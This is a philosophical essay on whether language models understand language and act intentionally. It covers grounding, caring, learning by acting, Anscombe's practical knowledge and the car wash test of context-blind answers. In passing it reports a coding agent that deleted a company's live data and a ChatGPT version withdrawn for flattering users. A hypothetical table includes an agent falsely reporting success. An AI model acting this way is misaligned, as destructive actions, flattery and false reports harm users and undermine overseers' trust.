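Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this to neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols. They distinguish five kinds of connection that researchers have called "grounding", including links to perception and movement and links to communication between speakers. They argue that the problem concerns only *referential* grounding, which is what makes an internal state about a particular thing in the world, such as bears.

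As in their reply to Butlin, they think that training on human ratings can provide referential grounding. They think neither a body nor images are necessary or sufficient for it. A model trained only on text could have it even if one trained on photographs with captions did not. If they are right, a model's words could be about bears even though the model had never acted, because the raters and engineers had acted instead.

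Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It at least answers the objection that a model fails to understand simply because its words aren't about anything. However, grounding isn't enough for understanding, since a honeybee's dance is about the location of flowers, but few people would say that the bee understands geography.

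Bender and Koller's argument covers only language models in their sense of the term, systems trained only to predict text, though later discussions often overlook this limit. They say it doesn't apply to systems trained further on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the data for those tasks contain more than form. Chat assistants have also had further training. If a user writes "Do you know how to boil an egg?", human raters will prefer instructions to the answer "yes", and their choice carries information about what the user wanted. The octopus received no such information. Whether a model learns enough from it is an empirical question that an argument about learning from pure form can't settle.

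### "Computers don't give a damn"

Writing in 1979 about what it takes to understand a story, the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". In his view, only a being that cares who it is can care about things like guilt and self-respect, and only such a being can really read. By caring, he meant that things matter to the being, whether or not it is kind, so a villain can follow a tragedy too.

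Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished *reckoning*, the calculating ability that computers have in abundance, from *judgment*, which is thought committed to the world and responsible for getting it right. Someone with judgment cares whether her picture of a situation is true, so she notices when it no longer fits.

People can understand a good deal without caring much. A bored tax adviser may understand her clients' affairs completely. People with auto-activation deficit, a condition caused by damage deep in the brain, sit for hours without starting anything and show little interest in what happens around them. When someone prompts them, they can often answer questions and solve problems fairly normally. Haugeland could reply that they came to understand things by caring about them for decades before the injury.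 Their condition shows that people can still understand things after they have mostly stopped caring, but not that they could have come to understand them without ever caring.

The case for caring is stronger for judgments about what matters. Suppose a man asks a chat assistant to cut his wedding speech by half, and it removes the paragraph about the bride's late father because that paragraph has no jokes. The assistant might still explain very well why families mention the dead at weddings. A friend of the couple would have kept the paragraph without having to think about it. But a professional speechwriter who had never met them would probably have kept it too, so one can learn what matters to other people without sharing their concern. Caring adds a reason to look for problems that nobody has mentioned.

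Training on human ratings gives a model a partial substitute, since people rate answers higher for addressing what they care about. But what pleases people is not always what matters to them. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change meant to make it more agreeable and supportive made it flatter users and become less useful. They call chatbots' supportiveness a shallow simulation, but leave open whether artificial agents would need emotion to solve problems as generally as people do.

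Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to connect caring directly with the understanding of language. The argument starts from the observation that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, which is a kind of respect. It then goes as follows:

1. If someone respects us in a cooperative conversation, we owe them respect in return.
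2. We don't owe language models this respect.
3. So language models don't respect us, and are not cooperative speakers.

Almotahari then argues that models cannot make assertions, and that this casts doubt on whether they know what words mean. The second premise is unlikely to persuade anyone who is undecided, because if we don't know whether a model cares about getting things right for us, we don't know whether we owe it anything. The last step is also doubtful, because a con man doesn't care about getting things right for his victims, but he depends on knowing exactly what his words mean to them.

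In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) instead makes accountability the central issue. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes language as a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who asserts something commits to defending it, and others can hold her to that. Fenoglio argues that a model takes on no commitments, however capable it becomes. People decide whether its output is correct and what to do with it, and they are responsible for the consequences.

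Lin describes a legal case that fits this view, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. But being accountable is different from understanding. No court would hold a six-year-old to a contract to sell her bicycle, even if she understood that she was giving it up. Fenoglio treats whether models understand as a secondary question, and says that no behaviour could show that a system has the right standing. That is reasonable for legal or social standing, but it means that the lack of such standing is poor evidence of what a model can or cannot understand.

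### Finding out by trying

Chai and Railton write that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". Someone who acts on an expectation also tests it, because the result may contradict it. A system that only receives information has fewer chances to detect its errors.

Acting also helps to separate causes from coincidences. Suppose a web shop is slow on 70% of the nights when its backup program runs, but on only 10% of the other nights. The backup looks guilty. However, the staff run it only on busy nights, when the number of orders slows the shop down whether or not the backup is running. If half of all nights are busy, and a technician runs the backup on nights chosen at random, the probability that the shop is slow is

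P(slow | do(backup)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

When the backup runs on randomly chosen nights, the probability of slowness is 0.4 both with and without it, so the backup makes no difference. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, "do(backup)" means that someone made the backup run instead of just observing that it ran. The old records alone give P(slow | backup) = 0.7, and the percentages from those records don't show that the backup isn't causing the slowness.

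This supports Goddu and colleagues' view that people learn about causes by acting and by watching others act. But a language model's training data, unlike the shop's old records, include reports of what happened when somebody tried something. If the technician writes, "We ran the backup on random nights and it made no difference," anyone who reads this has the result without repeating the experiment. Scientific papers, recipes and programmers' forums are full of such reports, and people rely on them for most of what they understand about causes. For example, few people who understand why vaccines work have ever tested one.

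*The Singleton Fallacy* imagines a brain in a vat that has read everything ever written about painting and bear attacks, and then gets a body. To paint a picture, it would certainly have to learn how to control a brush. Whether painting would also help it understand painting better depends on the kind of understanding. Much of what painters know about colour is in books, but the feel of the paint probably is not.

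Bender and Koller doubt that reading or listening can ever be enough for understanding, and cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking families learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Children seem to need someone who pays attention to the same things as they do. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines. Language models learn German grammar very well from text alone, which is roughly what the Dutch children failed to do with television, so children and models evidently have different limits.

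Reading does have a drawback, as Chai and Railton's argument shows. A reader who misunderstands a report may never find out, because the report stays the same whatever she expects. She also cannot read about an experiment that nobody has done. For example, thousands of people have written about slow web shops, but perhaps none about this one.

### Does training with tools provide the missing feedback?

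A language agent can run the experiment itself. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions. Reinforcement learning with tools trains models this way. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it and sees the output, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

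This is what the model in the Java example lacked. Bender and Koller considered the objection that code on GitHub includes *unit tests*, which specify what a piece of a program should output for a given input. They accepted that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. A coding agent gets much better data because it can choose its own inputs and see the real outputs. By Bender and Koller's own standard, it could therefore learn what programs mean.

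The feedback covers only some of what the agent writes about. Running programs teaches it about programs, and perhaps about servers and files, but not about bears. Engineers also train robots in simulated rooms, where mistakes do little harm, but Chai and Railton report that transferring skills from a simulation to the physical world is still a significant challenge. They also call language models' ability to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances "relatively shallow".

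An agent can learn what works without understanding why it works. A rat can learn to press a lever for food without knowing how the lever releases the food. A coding agent might learn that restarting a server often makes errors go away. To test whether it understands more than this, one could give it a server on which restarting would make things worse, and see whether it predicts this from the server's setup. An agent that had only learned the habit would restart the server anyway.

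Chat assistants also get some feedback. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that guide the wearer through a task. The software can't move anything, but it tracks what the wearer does and adjusts its instructions. An ordinary chat assistant can do something similar in text. If it tells a user to tighten the nut under a dripping tap and she replies that the drip is now worse, she has carried out an experiment that it suggested. It can use the result, at least for the rest of the conversation.

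### Competence without agency

Lin argues that enthusiasts and sceptics make opposite mistakes about understanding because both confuse competence with agency. Enthusiasts see a model perform well and write fluently in the first person, and infer that it has beliefs and goals. Sceptics point out that it predicts text and has no body, and infer that it has no access to meaning. Lin recommends asking separately which tasks a system can do reliably and what sort of agency people are attributing to it.

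One of Lin's examples comes from medicine. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed the patient separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% using conventional resources. We can conclude from these results that GPT-4 was competent at this task without deciding whether it wanted the patients to recover. The first trial also shows that a competent system may be little help if people don't use it well.

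In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) makes the related complaint that disputes about whether models take part in language conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. This is fair criticism of anyone who says "it has no goals, so it understands nothing" without further argument. But Haugeland, Bender and Koller, and Chai and Railton give reasons for thinking that understanding and agency are connected, and distinguishing the two doesn't refute those reasons. Lin's functional understanding is possible without agency, but mostly because it is defined as requiring only the appropriate use of information. The definition also leaves open how a system comes to have such understanding, and agency could be a good way to acquire it even if the two are distinct.

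The octopus argument does not apply to chat assistants or language agents, because their training goes beyond predicting text. It remains a serious argument about base models, although their training text includes many reports of what happened when people tried things. The argument from learning by acting still has some force against chat assistants. It is weak on subjects where other people have done the experiments and written them up, and stronger on the particular tap or server a user is asking about. Language agents do learn by acting, so the same argument is now a reason to expect them to understand at least the software they are trained to operate.

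The argument from caring gives us good reason to doubt the judgment of both chat assistants and language agents, but it doesn't show that either fails to understand. Poor judgment matters more in language agents because they can act before anyone corrects their mistakes. If a chat assistant cuts the wrong paragraph from a wedding speech, the groom can put it back before the wedding. A language agent with access to his email may already have sent the speech to the printer.

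## Does acting require knowing what one is doing?

A language agent that shortens a wedding speech and emails it to the printer may know that it is sending an email without knowing that it has left out the bride's late father. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defended the influential view that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this without observing herself. On this view, the agent sends the email intentionally only if it knows that it is sending it. If Anscombe was right, a system that never knows what it is doing has minimal agency at most.

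### One act, many descriptions

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in a sense that asks for the person's reason and not for a cause or evidence. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer. Holton's lecture notes, *Anscombe II*, quote her comparison with asking how much money someone has in his pocket, a question that still applies when the answer is "none". But Anscombe's question does not apply if the person replies, "I didn't know I was doing that."

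In Anscombe's example, a man sawing Smith's plank can say why he is sawing a plank, perhaps to make a shelf. But the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" does not apply, because he had no idea it was Smith's. The description an agent doesn't know can matter far more than the one he does. Oedipus intentionally struck a stranger who, unknown to him, was his father, so he struck his father unintentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* stresses that this was one action, not two.

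Anscombe's example of knowledge without observation is the way people normally know whether their knee is bent. They don't look or work it out from a tingle in the joint. By contrast, people learn about the movements of their gut only by observation, so those movements are not intentional. Holton points out that many people count the sense of limb position as a kind of perception. If they are right, the knee is a poor example, but the man with the saw can still say, without looking, that he is making a shelf.

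Knowing what one is doing is not enough to make it intentional. Anscombe imagines a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the water supply and poisoning the people inside. If he wants to kill them, each of these is a means to the next, and all four describe one intentional action. But suppose he knows about the poison and says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That is not a reason for poisoning anyone, so on her account he poisons them knowingly but not intentionally, much as Bob knew that his fire would destroy Alice's car. Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what he intended just by saying so. One can ask the same about a language agent's explanations.

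### The shopping list and the building site

Anscombe calls this knowledge *practical* and describes it, in a phrase from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys coffee when tea is on his list, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down tea, that mistake is in the detective's list. An agent's knowledge of her own action is like the shopper's list.

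Schwenkler's *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* gives the example of Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her grasp of how each step serves the next makes the steps one action rather than a series of movements. Unlike Anscombe, Schwenkler thinks practical knowledge can depend on perception. He thinks it is practical because of its part in producing the action.

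In Anscombe's purest case, a man directs the construction of a building he cannot see, only by giving orders and with no reports from the site. Anscombe thought he would need a superhuman imagination. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun 2016) argues that the director is the agent and the workmen are not, because he settles what to do next at every step. A language agent similarly affects the world by issuing commands, but it usually gets reports back.

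Anscombe's thesis faces a difficulty if the workmen ignore the orders, because no building goes up and the man can't know that he is building one. Some philosophers conclude that people have practical knowledge only of their intentions or attempts. Özaltun rejects this and holds that an agent knows what is actually happening. This view keeps Anscombe's thesis interesting but makes it easier to attack.

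### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson gave the best-known objection to the view that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. A man writes on a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between, pressing hard, and intends to make ten legible copies. He does not know whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is.

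The example threatens what Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* (2019), calls the practical knowledge principle. According to this principle, necessarily, if an agent is doing something intentionally under a description, she knows that she is doing it under that description. Davidson preferred a weaker principle, on which she need only know what she is doing under *some* description. The copier meets this condition because he knows that he is writing.

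Defenders of the stronger principle reply that the man is not making ten copies intentionally. Michael Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket to win, and Will Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. The ticket buyer and the runner can hope to succeed, but their success would be too lucky to be intentional. Thompson adds that someone making copies in the ordinary way can check the bottom sheet and start again if it is blank. That person knows the whole time that he is making ten copies, even if his first try fails.

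Small also has an argument about actions in progress. A woman can be walking to the shop even if a phone call makes her turn back halfway. She counts as walking there because her arrival would be no accident, since she has a plan and knows how to carry it out. It is then also no accident that her belief that she is walking there is true, so the belief looks like knowledge. The argument is convincing for a walk to the shop, but less so for things that even skilled people often fail to do.

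### A good batter and a dirty floor

Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, therefore replace the lucky copier with an expert. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat. The average player managed about 26%. Pujols's hits came from practice and control, so it would be odd to attribute them to luck. But when he swung, he generally couldn't know that he was getting a hit, because he failed nearly two times in three.

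A person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong, but Shepherd and Carter conclude that she can do something intentionally even if she could easily have failed. One of their examples is a cook who hates spilling egg on the counter but often does. When she cracks an egg cleanly, she still does so intentionally.

Carlotta Pavese has suggested that the agent need only know that she is likely enough to succeed by the means she is using. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of Ticha, a pessimistic basketball player who has a 50% chance of making a shot but thinks her chance is about 25%. If the ball goes in, she has scored intentionally, but she did not know her chances, because her belief about them was false.

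Piñeros Glasscock tries to refute the practical knowledge principle without relying on intuitions about unusual cases. In the example, Sisyphus is mopping a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floor and knows it, but by the end he is only moving dirty water around. Let C(n) mean that he is intentionally cleaning the floor at moment n, where the moments are a fraction of a second apart.

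1. C(0): he is intentionally cleaning at the start.
2. If C(n), then he knows that C(n). This is the practical knowledge principle.
3. If he knows that C(n), then C(n+1). The two moments are so alike that if he were no longer cleaning at the second, he could easily have been wrong at the first, and so would not have known.

The last two premises take us from C(0) to C(1), from C(1) to C(2), and so on to the final moment, when he is clearly not cleaning. Piñeros Glasscock keeps the third premise, which rests on a general view of knowledge, and gives up the second.

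The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap, and it may depend partly on the vagueness of "cleaning". Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, defend a revised knowledge condition that they say escapes the argument. Shepherd and Carter think that cases like Pujols's also count against the revised condition, because his control can be exactly the same whether or not he gets a hit.

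### Which principle survives?

Davidson's weaker principle is compatible with both examples, because Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat and Sisyphus knows that he is pushing a mop. But Peacocke (2018), in *Comment on Action and Luminosity*, points out that if Piñeros Glasscock's argument works, it also refutes the weaker principle, and even the claim that people must know what they are trying to do.

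We can see why from a case where there is no other description under which the agent might know what he is doing. Suppose a man hums to himself in bed until he falls asleep. At some point he stops doing anything intentionally. By the same reasoning as before, there must be a moment just before that when he is still humming intentionally but no longer knows, under any description, what he is doing.

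Such exceptions are borderline cases of action. In a 2019 book that Shepherd and Carter discuss, Schwenkler says that people who act intentionally typically know what they are doing, and that exceptions need a special explanation. Shepherd and Carter reply that the exceptions are common. Baseball shows that they are right about the strong principle, but the weaker one survives, that someone who acts intentionally will *normally* know what she is doing under at least one description. It would be very strange for a batter not to know that he was doing anything at all. Even Sarah Paul's absent-minded driver, who signals left out of habit without realising it, presumably knows that she is driving.

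### One command, five descriptions

Suppose a groom tells a language agent, "Cut my speech by half and send it to the printer." The agent removes several paragraphs, including the one about the bride's late father, and runs a single command that emails the result to a print shop. The shop, which the bride's brother owns, prints 100 copies of whatever arrives and charges for them. Running that command fits at least five descriptions, and the agent might know what it is doing under some of them but not others.

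| What the agent is doing | Evidence that it knows this | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Running an email command | It predicts the software's reply before the reply arrives | It runs the command when the groom has only asked what the command would look like |
| Sending the speech to the printer | If the email bounces, it looks for the right address and tries again | It reports success although the email bounced |
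| Ordering 100 copies | It checks the price and the number of guests first | It sends the email a second time to be safe |
| Leaving out the bride's father | It points out the cut to the groom before sending | It makes the same cut, with the same explanation, whoever the paragraph is about |
| Showing the speech to the bride's brother | It has read who owns the shop, and asks him to keep the speech secret | Nothing it has read names the owner |

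None of this evidence is conclusive. An agent that cuts the paragraph regardless might still know whom it is leaving out, just as the man at the pump knew about the poison and didn't care. Asking the agent afterwards would not settle whether it knew, because it might work out the significance of the cut only when asked. Researchers could get better evidence by finding the internal state that carries the information about the father and changing it, as they did with the discs in Othello-GPT. If the agent then handled the paragraph differently, it had been using the information when it made the cut.

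Anscombe's example of a shopping list suggests another test for practical knowledge. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's notes don't match the purchases, the mistake is in the notes. Now suppose an agent tells a groom that it has sent a document to a shop, and the shop replies that only the first page arrived. The agent could correct its report to the groom, as the detective would correct his notes, or it could send the missing pages, which would treat the mismatch as a mistake in what it did. But a thermostat also changes the room to match its setting, so sending the pages is evidence of practical knowledge only if the agent represents what it is doing.

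It is harder to say whether a language agent could know any of this without observation, since each word the model generates becomes part of its input. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had an internal plan for its rhyme before it wrote the line. If an agent had a similar state that specified where the speech was going before it wrote the command, that state would be the nearest equivalent to a person's knowledge of what she is about to do. If Schwenkler is right that practical knowledge can depend on perception, the fact that the agent also relies on the software's replies would not rule out such knowledge.

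When people say that an agent didn't know what it was doing, they usually have one description of the action in mind. The coding agent at PocketOS may have known that it was running a delete command without knowing that it was destroying a company's live data. If so, and if it had a reason for running the command, its action could have been intentional when described as running the command but not when described as destroying the data.

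### Agency that needs no knowledge

Floridi holds that language models are agents without intelligence, and on his view agency does not require knowledge. In a 2004 paper, he and Sanders described an agent as a system within an environment that initiates a change in it, affects it or exerts power over it. They gave the example of a man called Jan and accepted that this definition does not distinguish him from an earthquake.

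Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that this makes "agent" too broad to explain anything. If both Jan and an earthquake are agents, we might as well call them causes or forces. Any useful distinction then has to come from an adjective, as in "moral agent" or "intelligence-free agent". In van Lier's narrower sense, an agent has some control over how it changes its surroundings, so Jan is an agent and an earthquake is not.

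Her example of a self-driving laboratory shows why the narrower sense is useful. In this laboratory, an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. The system is an agent on the broad definition, but on hers we first have to ask whether choosing among the experiments that a robotic arm allows is autonomy or just a higher level of automation.

The objection is less damaging to Floridi's other account, which requires interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity, because an earthquake does not adapt to anything. That account does not mention knowledge either, but it conflicts little with Anscombe's, because Floridi thinks that AI systems act without intention and Anscombe's thesis is only about intentional action. She could agree that a system can change the world successfully without knowing anything, and add that it makes no sense to ask what its reason was.

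Van Lier also argues that a language model's writing involves intelligence, because a person has to choose the prompt, check the result and correct it. On this view, the user and the model together form a *collaborative agent*, and the user supplies the understanding. This reasonably describes how people used ChatGPT in 2023, but it fits the groom less well, because he wrote one sentence and did not read the email before it went out. He understands why the paragraph about his father-in-law matters, but his understanding had no influence on the cut.

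### From answering to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go to the other extreme from Floridi. In full, their argument from answering questions to having a mind has six steps:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
3. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs about it.
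4. Answering a question is a speech act, and speech acts are actions.
5. Anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
6. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, though its mind may differ from ours in some ways. They present the first step as a simple observation that needs no theory. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We don't first work out what a language is, a question linguists still disagree about.

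Cappelen and Dever offer a supporting argument for readers who distrust the observation. They claim that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and if pressed would put the success rate well above 99%. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. Since countless people who have used language models judge that the models say and believe things, Cappelen and Dever conclude that there is strong evidence that the models do, which we should accept unless we find evidence against it. They don't think ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, is much of a counterexample, because it didn't fool people for long. One company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person called the conversation ridiculous after ELIZA had produced four sentences.

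The success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. A bank clerk who has never mistaken a bus ticket for a banknote has a perfect record, but we can infer little from it about how well she would spot a forgery. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long, sensible conversation was a person, so fluent conversation was an excellent sign of a mind. But training on human writing and human ratings would lead language models to produce many of the usual signs whether or not they had minds. Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't just react to familiar bodies, since they also attribute thoughts to fictional creatures quite unlike us. This shows that our judgment is flexible, but not that it is accurate about a new kind of thing.

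The word "answer" is also ambiguous. In a weak sense, a system answers a question if it produces output that correctly settles it, and anyone can observe that ChatGPT does this. In a strong sense, answering means telling somebody something, which involves intending to. The fourth step needs the strong sense, but observing the output only shows that ChatGPT answers in the weak sense. Cappelen and Dever argue that the ordinary way of talking is not loose talk or pretence. But even if people mean it literally when they say that ChatGPT answered, they might mean it in the weak sense.

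Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude has answered "Madrid" but denies that it knows the capital of Spain. They say that his denial makes Claude's success look like a fluke and leaves him no basis for trusting it about geography again. But Adam could deny that Claude has knowledge and still trust it, because he knows that it contains accurate information and reliably draws on it. If that information guides many different answers, he is close to accepting the substance of the third step, though he doesn't call it knowledge, but he has still been given no reason to accept the fourth.

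A reply can come from knowledge without being intentional. Suppose a sleeping woman mumbles "Madrid" when her husband asks her for the capital of Spain. Her reply comes from something she knows, but she isn't acting intentionally and has no idea that she is speaking. A chat assistant could similarly have accurate information that reliably produces correct replies, with no intention behind them.

Cappelen and Dever treat the links between mental states as evidence, not necessary truths, so they would not regard the sleeper as a refutation. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife in his hand, we should suspect him, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Likewise, we should take answering as evidence of intention unless we have a specific reason not to. This is fair, but we have specific reasons for caution about language models. Their apparent goals can change with small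 changes in wording, and their rankings of countries and policies had no detectable effect on how well they wrote.

Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. Getting from answering to having goals takes three inferences: answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. If each were 90% reliable and they failed independently, all three would hold about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Cappelen and Dever could object that the inferences are not independent, because evidence for one mental state supports the others. That is true of people, who normally have all these states together, but the argument still has to show that language models also have either all of them or none.

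The links can also be used in the other direction. If answering implies having intentions and goals, then evidence that a model has no stable goals is also evidence that it isn't answering in the strong sense. Cappelen and Dever recognise this move, and devote much of their book to objections that start from something models supposedly lack. But strengthening the links does not by itself help their case, because stronger links make the first step depend more on the evidence about goals, which is mixed.

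Their list does not include a link from acting to knowing what one is doing. If we add the principle that survived the objections to Anscombe, a model that answers questions intentionally should normally know, under some description, what it is doing. Researchers can test this prediction about the model's states when it answers without first deciding what to call its output.

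## What do context-blind answers show about understanding?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where he wanted to wash his car. All four recommended walking, but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. The exchange spread widely, and some people took it as proof that language models don't understand what they say.

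The answer is a clear example of context-blind behaviour, because walking is good advice for most 50-metre trips but not for this one. Seeing why takes no special knowledge, so the mistake seems to reveal more about understanding than a wrong answer about tax law would.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many AI models, had each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose "walk". He then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. Success on this question is evidently a poor guide to a model's general ability, since one of the five was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times in ten.

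The usual justification for "walk" was that the distance was short and walking would save fuel. Some other answers are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer included the point that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but its conclusion was still "walk". Claude Opus 4.5's answer was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, although the car was at home. Perplexity's model Sonar gave the right answer on its first attempt, but for a bizarre reason. Its argument was that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Its next ten answers contained the same argument but all ended with "walk".

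Many people defended the models by saying that humans would fail too. The company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over their ten attempts. However, each person answered only once, with two buttons and little time to think, so the survey doesn't show whether the other 28.5% would have kept making the same mistake, as 33 of the models did on all ten attempts.

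### Changing the distance and changing the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at what determines the answer. They used seven open-weight models, because researchers can read the exact probabilities that these models give to each word. For each question, they computed a score:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". For example, a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable (e^2.2 ≈ 9).

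They asked about washing a car, filling it with petrol and replacing a flat tyre, with six wordings of each. Six of the models together got only 9 of 108 prompts right, while GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18. The tyre question is doubtful, since driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel and a sensible person might take the wheel off and carry it. But the six models did even worse on the other two questions, getting only 3 of 72 prompts right.

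The researchers then changed parts of the question. Changing the distance to 100 km shifted the six models' scores about 9 to 38 times as much, on average, as changing the goal to buying a coffee. This comparison is rough because 100 km is an extreme change. When they instead replaced each phrase with a vaguer one, the ratio was between about 1 and 19.

Their best evidence comes from varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 km, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, it would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Its score would stay below zero, however much its score for the coffee shop changed. In fact, the two scores fell together as the distance grew:

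s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift toward driving, ranging from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. At 10 metres, Qwen3-8B scored +13.8 for coffee and +5.0 for the car wash. It began to favour driving at 1 km for coffee and at 200 metres for the car wash. The errand affected the answer, but only as one factor weighed against distance.

GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern. It only slightly favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to change its answer to "drive". Its success was also fragile. In Wunderlich's survey, which required a reason, it answered correctly only once in ten attempts.

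The shared curve suggests that these models do not apply a rule that the car must be there. The shift could reflect some information about where the car needs to be, or only an association between the words "car" and "drive". In this experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the scores don't show how they would answer if they could reason first.

### Which unstated facts matter?

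The car wash question is a simple example of the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. AI researchers at the time were writing programs that reasoned in formal logic from explicit statements. To predict the result of an action, such a program needed statements about what the action changes and what it leaves the same. Walking to the car wash changes the walker's location, but not the car's location or colour, or the price of petrol. A program that deals with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts might need almost 100,000 statements just to cover what stays the same.

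Logicians later found compact ways to say that facts persist unless something changes them. Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem, asking how anyone finds the few facts that matter without going through all the ones that don't. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that checks all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still checking, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

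Someone who hears the car wash question has to use the unstated fact that the car stays at home if she walks. The question also doesn't mention that the car wash is open, that the car has fuel or that she owns shoes. People usually pick out the relevant fact without considering the others.

Language models don't need a list of everything that stays the same, so they avoid the frame problem in its 1969 form. But they still need to give weight to the right facts. Most questions about whether to walk or drive depend mainly on distance, so training would teach a model to give distance a lot of weight. The car wash question closely resembles those questions but has a different answer.

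### Facts, steps and long instructions

If a model goes wrong because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a distance of 100 metres and 20 attempts under each condition:

| What the model received besides the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
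| The role, and facts about the user, including that her car was in the driveway | 30% |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn | 85% |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 95% |
| All of these, and some background about why the car needed washing | 100% |

Making the model state the task helped much more than telling it where the car was. Under the fourth condition, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

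After the model answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected its answer 19 times out of 20. As Jo acknowledges, this question is leading, and "Are you sure?" would have been a better test.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the same short instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when the same four steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview coaching product, the model was right 0% or 30% of the time, depending on the user profile in the prompt. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply from the product opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and then told the user to drive. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 on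 the question without any instructions, so we can't tell how much the four steps contributed to its perfect score.

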